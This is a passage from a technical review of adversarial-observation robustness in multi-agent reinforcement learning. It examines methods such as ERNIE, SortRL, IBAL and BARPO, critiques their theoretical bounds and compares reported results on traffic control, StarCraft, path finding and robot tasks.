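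The assumption about transitions usually fails in a simulator without randomness. Two slightly different states usually lead to two different next states, so the next-state distributions don't overlap, however close the original states are, and L_P is infinite. Simulated robots that obey physical laws, which Bukharin and colleagues give as examples of smooth environments, can therefore violate the assumption. It can hold if the motion includes random noise.

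Bukharin and colleagues also write that their results carry over to teams if one treats the joint action as a single action. For Theorem 3.2, this fails when the agents choose independently. Suppose the state is a number x between −1 and 1, and two agents each go left or right. They earn (1−x)/2 if both go left, (1+x)/2 if both go right, and nothing otherwise. With a shared coin toss, they could shift gradually from "both left" to "both right" as x rises. Independent agents can't, because if their probabilities change continuously and they do well at both ends, agent 1 must go each way half of the time at some x. There the team loses at least half of the best possible reward, which amounts to at least 0.25 points. The agents can confine this loss to a narrow range of x, but only by making their policies steep there.

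### The training penalty

For an agent with observation o, the ERNIE penalty is

R(o) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(π(o + δ), π(o))

For stochastic policies, D is the KL divergence. For deterministic policies and Q-learning, it is a distance between the network's outputs. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times the average penalty, summed over the agents. Unlike Zhou and Liu's action loss, this penalty doesn't discourage randomness itself.

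The usual procedure searches for the worst δ by gradient steps and then treats it as fixed during the policy update, although a small change in the policy can make a very different δ the worst one. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that this makes multi-agent training, which is already unstable, even less stable. They instead use a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which the policy moves first and the perturbation responds. They write δ as the result of K gradient steps, which makes it a function of the policy's parameters, and the policy update accounts for how δ will respond. The printed formula for these steps doesn't bring δ back into the ball, so a strict L2 limit needs an additional projection step.

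In cooperative navigation with three agents, 50 episodes of training took 1.8 seconds with ERNIE, compared with 1.1 seconds for ordinary MADDPG and 3.3 seconds for M3DDPG.

### From the penalty to a guarantee

Theorem 3.3 in the same paper bounds the value gap by 2L_π ε/(1−γ)². Here L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant, with the change in the policy measured by summing the absolute changes in probability over all actions, which is twice the total variation distance. The proof gives half the stated bound, which agrees with the corrected form of the 2020 single-agent bound. The theorem doesn't require a smooth environment, and it allows the attacker's rule to change over time.

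Suppose an agent's action distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most 0.2 per unit of L2 length, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.05 at each step. The distance between the action distributions on true and false observations is at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the gap, out of a possible 20, is at most 4 by Theorem 3.3 and at most 1.8 by the coupling bound. For three such agents, each with its own budget, the joint distance is at most 0.030 and the coupling bound is 4.7. If the budget of 0.05 is in L∞ and the observation has 18 features, the perturbation can have an L2 length of up to 0.21, which raises the coupling bound for one agent from 1.8 to 6.1.

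This reasoning fails if the agents always take the action with the highest estimated value, because their choice still switches abruptly where the top two values cross, no matter how smooth ERNIE makes the values.

For a single agent, such a switch may do little harm, because the two actions are almost equally good where their values cross. Suppose the agent uses the true optimal values, and the attacker shows it another possible state within distance ε. The action that looks best there is at most 2L_Qε worse than the best action in the true state, so the gap is at most 2L_Qε/(1−γ). With L_Q = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2. (Bukharin and colleagues don't give this bound, but it follows from their result on L_Q.)

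The argument doesn't extend to teams, because agents with different false observations can take a combination of actions that wouldn't suit any single state. In the corridor, misleading both robots makes them act as if they had swapped places, but misleading only one sends them to the same end, which reduces the value more.

Training also lowers only the average penalty over the states it samples, while the theorem needs the maximum over all states. A penalty near zero at the end of training is therefore not a certificate, even if the gradient search finds the worst perturbation in every sampled state. If the distance is 0.001 in 99 percent of sampled states and 0.5 in the rest, the average is only 0.006, but the theorem must use 0.5, which gives a coupling bound of 18.2 out of 20. An attacker may be able to steer the team towards the states where the distance is 0.5.

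### Traffic lights and particle worlds

In the traffic experiments, four agents control the lights on a two-by-two grid of intersections and act once per second. Long queues, delays, emergency stops and frequent light changes lower their reward, while each vehicle that passes raises it. Bukharin and colleagues added ERNIE to two training algorithms, QCOMBO and COMA, and give these average rewards for COMA under random observation noise:

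| Training | No noise | Noise level 0.1 | Noise level 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COMA | −94.0 | −108.1 | −113.2 |
| ERNIE without the leader-follower form | −83.1 | −84.7 | −101.4 |
| Full ERNIE | −78.4 | −86.4 | −102.5 |

Both versions of ERNIE scored higher than ordinary COMA in every column, but much of that advantage was present without noise. At a noise level of 0.1, full ERNIE lost 8 points and ordinary COMA lost 14. At 1.0, full ERNIE lost 24 points and ordinary COMA lost 19, and ERNIE stayed ahead only because it had started 16 points higher. The version without the leader-follower form lost the least at both levels, so in this test the leader-follower form raised the score without noise but did not make the policies more resistant to noise.

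Bukharin and colleagues also copied the four trained agents to control larger grids. On a six-by-six grid, ERNIE improved QCOMBO's score from −321 to −153, but COMA's fell slightly, from −331 to −337. Their variant of the penalty that uses random Gaussian perturbations instead of the worst ones worked well against Gaussian noise but poorly when the cars' speed changed.

In four particle-world tasks, ERNIE did at least as well as MADDPG at every noise level, though the paper shows these results only as curves. Networks with 128 or 256 units per layer performed better under strong disturbances than networks with 32 or 64. None of these results measures the worst case, which can be far more damaging than random noise.

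### Networks that are Lipschitz by construction

A network's architecture can guarantee a Lipschitz constant for every input, including those that never occurred in training. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduces SortRL, a policy network with this guarantee for the L∞ norm. Each unit in the network adds a learned offset to each of its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them and computes a weighted sum, using fixed, non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. None of these operations can increase the largest change among the inputs, so a perturbation with an L∞ norm of ε changes each action's score by at most ε.

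The agent takes the action with the highest score. If that score exceeds the second-highest by more than 2ε, no permitted perturbation can change the action. This check requires only one pass through the network, and it also covers L2 attacks of the same size. If no layer can increase the L2 distance between two inputs, the network is 1-Lipschitz in L2, and a margin of more than √2 · ε is enough to rule out a change of action under those L2 attacks.

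For greedy agents, this supplies the missing step in the argument. If every agent's lead is large enough, the joint action stays the same however many agents the attacker reaches, so the errors don't add up across the team. But Nie and colleagues tested only single agents.

The network learned to imitate an ordinary agent, with an extra loss when an action's lead over the alternatives was too small. The scores below are for the Atari game RoadRunner under a ten-step gradient attack. RADIAL is an earlier method that trains ordinary networks using bounds on how much their outputs can change.

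| RoadRunner agent | No attack | L∞, ε = 1/255 | L∞, ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 |
| RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 |
| SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 40,905 |

At ε = 1/255, the check certified 99.98 percent of SortRL's actions in this game. A single uncertified action voids the guarantee for an episode. If such actions occurred independently, about 82 percent of episodes with 1,000 decisions would have none.

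If two states require different actions and lie a distance D apart, no architecture can give an agent a certified radius of more than D/2 in both. In the corridor, that limit is 0.2 metres, so a Lipschitz network would protect the agent no better than any other network against a shift of half a metre.

### Training for broken cooperation in StarCraft

While ERNIE prepares agents for small changes in many features, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* prepares them to lose sight of each other. Its training method, IBAL, randomly splits the team into two groups in each episode. An attacker estimates which features of an agent's observation reveal most about the other group's actions and sets them to zero. At some steps, the attacker also replaces an agent's action with one as unrelated as possible to the other group's actions. On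 the 2s3z map, the attacker isolates a single agent and zeroes 32 of the 80 numbers in that agent's observation.

The paper compares IBAL with other ways of training QMIX teams. The table averages the paper's win rates over six StarCraft maps. The gradient attack takes one step and alters the observation of one randomly chosen agent at a time.

| Training | No attack | Gradient attack (L∞, ε = 0.1) | Interaction-breaking attack (no norm) |
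|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 97% | 74% | 6% |
| ERNIE | 97% | 85% | 7% |
| Against a learned observation attack | 97% | 91% | 11% |
| Against the gradient attack | 97% | 97% | 9% |
| IBAL | 99% | 93% | 86% |

ERNIE helped against small perturbations but hardly at all against the loss of whole blocks of information, as one would expect, since its penalty covers only a small ball around each observation. Training against the gradient attack gave the best protection against that attack but almost none against the loss of information blocks. IBAL did well against both, although it never trained on gradient perturbations. Its teams also coped better with a missing member. On 2s3z with one unit disabled, IBAL won 82 percent of its battles, and no other method won more than 8 percent.

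The last column measures more than an observation attack. On three of the six maps, the attack is also set to replace the isolated agent's action at every step, so that agent could not carry out its own choices even with perfect observations.

### Path finding with two stages of training

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* combines adversarial training with an idea from randomized smoothing. Four agents share one policy and must reach separate goals on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. Each agent observes 75 numbers describing the nearby obstacles, the other agents and the direction of its goal.

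In the first stage of training, gradient attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.15 alter 30 percent of the observations. The attacks target a frozen copy of an ordinary policy, because in early trials an attacker that changed along with the agents made their behaviour almost deterministic. Two penalties discourage the policy from responding differently to nearby observations. The procedure keeps the version that scores best under attack. The second stage adds a term that rewards a larger certified L2 radius.

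*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* reports the percentage of agents that reached their goals in time. The 21 disturbances in the table include gradient attacks of various sizes and several kinds of random sensor error. The last two columns give the worst result from five runs of a ten-step gradient attack, each started from a different random point.

| Policy | No attack | Average of 21 disturbances | Worst of the 21 | Ten-step attack, L∞ 0.20 | Ten-step attack, L∞ 0.30 |
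|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| First stage only | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| Both stages | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

Robust training barely changed success rates without an attack, but how much protection it gave is less clear. The paper attributes the ordinary policy's 2.5 percent success rate to a single gradient step with an L∞ budget of 0.20. A ten-step search within the same budget should do at least as much damage, yet it left that policy with a 72.5 percent success rate. Either the ten-step search missed much more damaging perturbations or one of the figures is wrong, so the results for the robust policies may also be far from their worst cases.

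The second stage also used 50,000 additional training steps, more attacked observations and a stronger incentive to explore, so its gain may not come from the certified-radius term. The certified radius averaged 0.14 in L2, whereas an L∞ budget of 0.20 on 75 numbers allows an L2 length of up to 1.7. The radius also applies only to a version of the policy that votes over noisy observations, which succeeds only about 65 percent of the time without an attack.

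### Keeping the task learnable

An attack in training can be so strong that the agent has nothing left to learn from. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. Blinding the agent in an open field has little effect, but if the attacker blinds it on the bridge, no amount of training will help.

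They therefore vary the size of the attack from state to state. An attack preserves a fraction α of the reward if an agent that has adapted to it can still achieve

worst-case value + α · (value without attack − worst-case value)

If the value is 100 without an attack and 20 in the worst case, α = 0.6 requires an achievable value of at least 68. Larger values of α make the attacks milder and the agent less cautious. At α = 0.6, roughly speaking, training favours a safer action only if its advantage in the worst case is more than 1.5 times the value it loses without an attack.

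In practice, a learned critic predicts the reward for attacks of different sizes, and the method searches for the largest attack that meets the condition. The attack's direction follows the gradient of the action's value in the true state, which the section on aircraft identified as the right target.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, with an L2 budget of 0.3 and occasional larger attacks of up to 0.5. Agents trained with a fixed attack size were robust mainly to attacks of about that size, while training with random sizes gave broader protection. The agent trained with α = 0.6 scored higher than both at every non-zero attack size in the main comparison. It also scored higher than the agent trained with random sizes when there was no attack. The results are presented as curves from three training runs and cover only one agent in one task.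 Schott and colleagues leave teams of agents to future work.

### Whether robustness costs reward

Schott and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of clean reward depends on how strong the training attacks are. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) examines this loss in four single-robot tasks, comparing ordinary PPO, training for the highest value under the strongest attack, and the paper's own method, BARPO. The values of ε match those in Zhang and colleagues' L∞ tests. Each cell gives the average return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under any of six attacks.

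| Task | Ordinary PPO | Worst-case training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant, ε = 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training cut the clean return by 32 to 72 percent. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute this loss to the training process rather than to a conflict between robustness and good performance. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and can stop at one that no small step improves. Fragile policies have very low values under the strongest attack, even if they lie on the way to a policy that is both robust and good. Training then gets stuck at a robust but mediocre policy. In a game with two states and two actions, this happened from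 about a third of the starting points.

BARPO trains on the ordinary objective and against a weaker adversary, which changes the action distribution as much as possible instead of minimizing the value. This restored most of the clean return and raised the attacked return. On Ant, BARPO left a larger gap than worst-case training did (2,199 points versus 61), but its agent earned 71 percent more under attack.

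The claim that the goals don't conflict assumes that false observations leave the optimal action unchanged, as Li, Lv and colleagues require. The best policy without an attack is then also the best one under attack. The corridor violates this assumption, because a shift of half a metre can make the wrong direction look correct. There, the fixed directions that withstand the attack earn less than the sharp rule when there is no attack, and a better training method can't remove that loss.

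Other studies found that robust training raised reward even without attacks or noise. ERNIE improved COMA's traffic score by 16 points without noise. On a StarCraft map with randomly varied Terran units, IBAL won 78 percent of its battles when it was not attacked, compared with 61 percent for ordinary QMIX. SortRL scored 9.1 in the video game Jumper, while the agent it had learned to imitate scored 8.7. Nie and colleagues also report small losses for SortRL in two simpler control tasks.

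These gains mostly occurred where the ordinary agents had room to improve. The traffic agents, for example, trained for only five episodes of 3,000 steps each. After so little training, a smoothness penalty or altered observations may simply help the agents generalize, as similar techniques do in image recognition. On the original StarCraft maps, ordinary teams already win about 97 percent of their battles, which leaves little room for improvement.

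The loss of clean return also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. The large losses came from optimizing the value under the strongest attack available, whereas ERNIE and BARPO keep the ordinary objective and add a penalty or a weaker adversary. A weak baseline can also make the loss look small. BARPO's clean return of 4,837 on HalfCheetah is 4 percent below that of the ordinary agent in the same study, but 32 percent below the 7,117 that Zhang and colleagues reported for an ordinary PPO agent in 2021.
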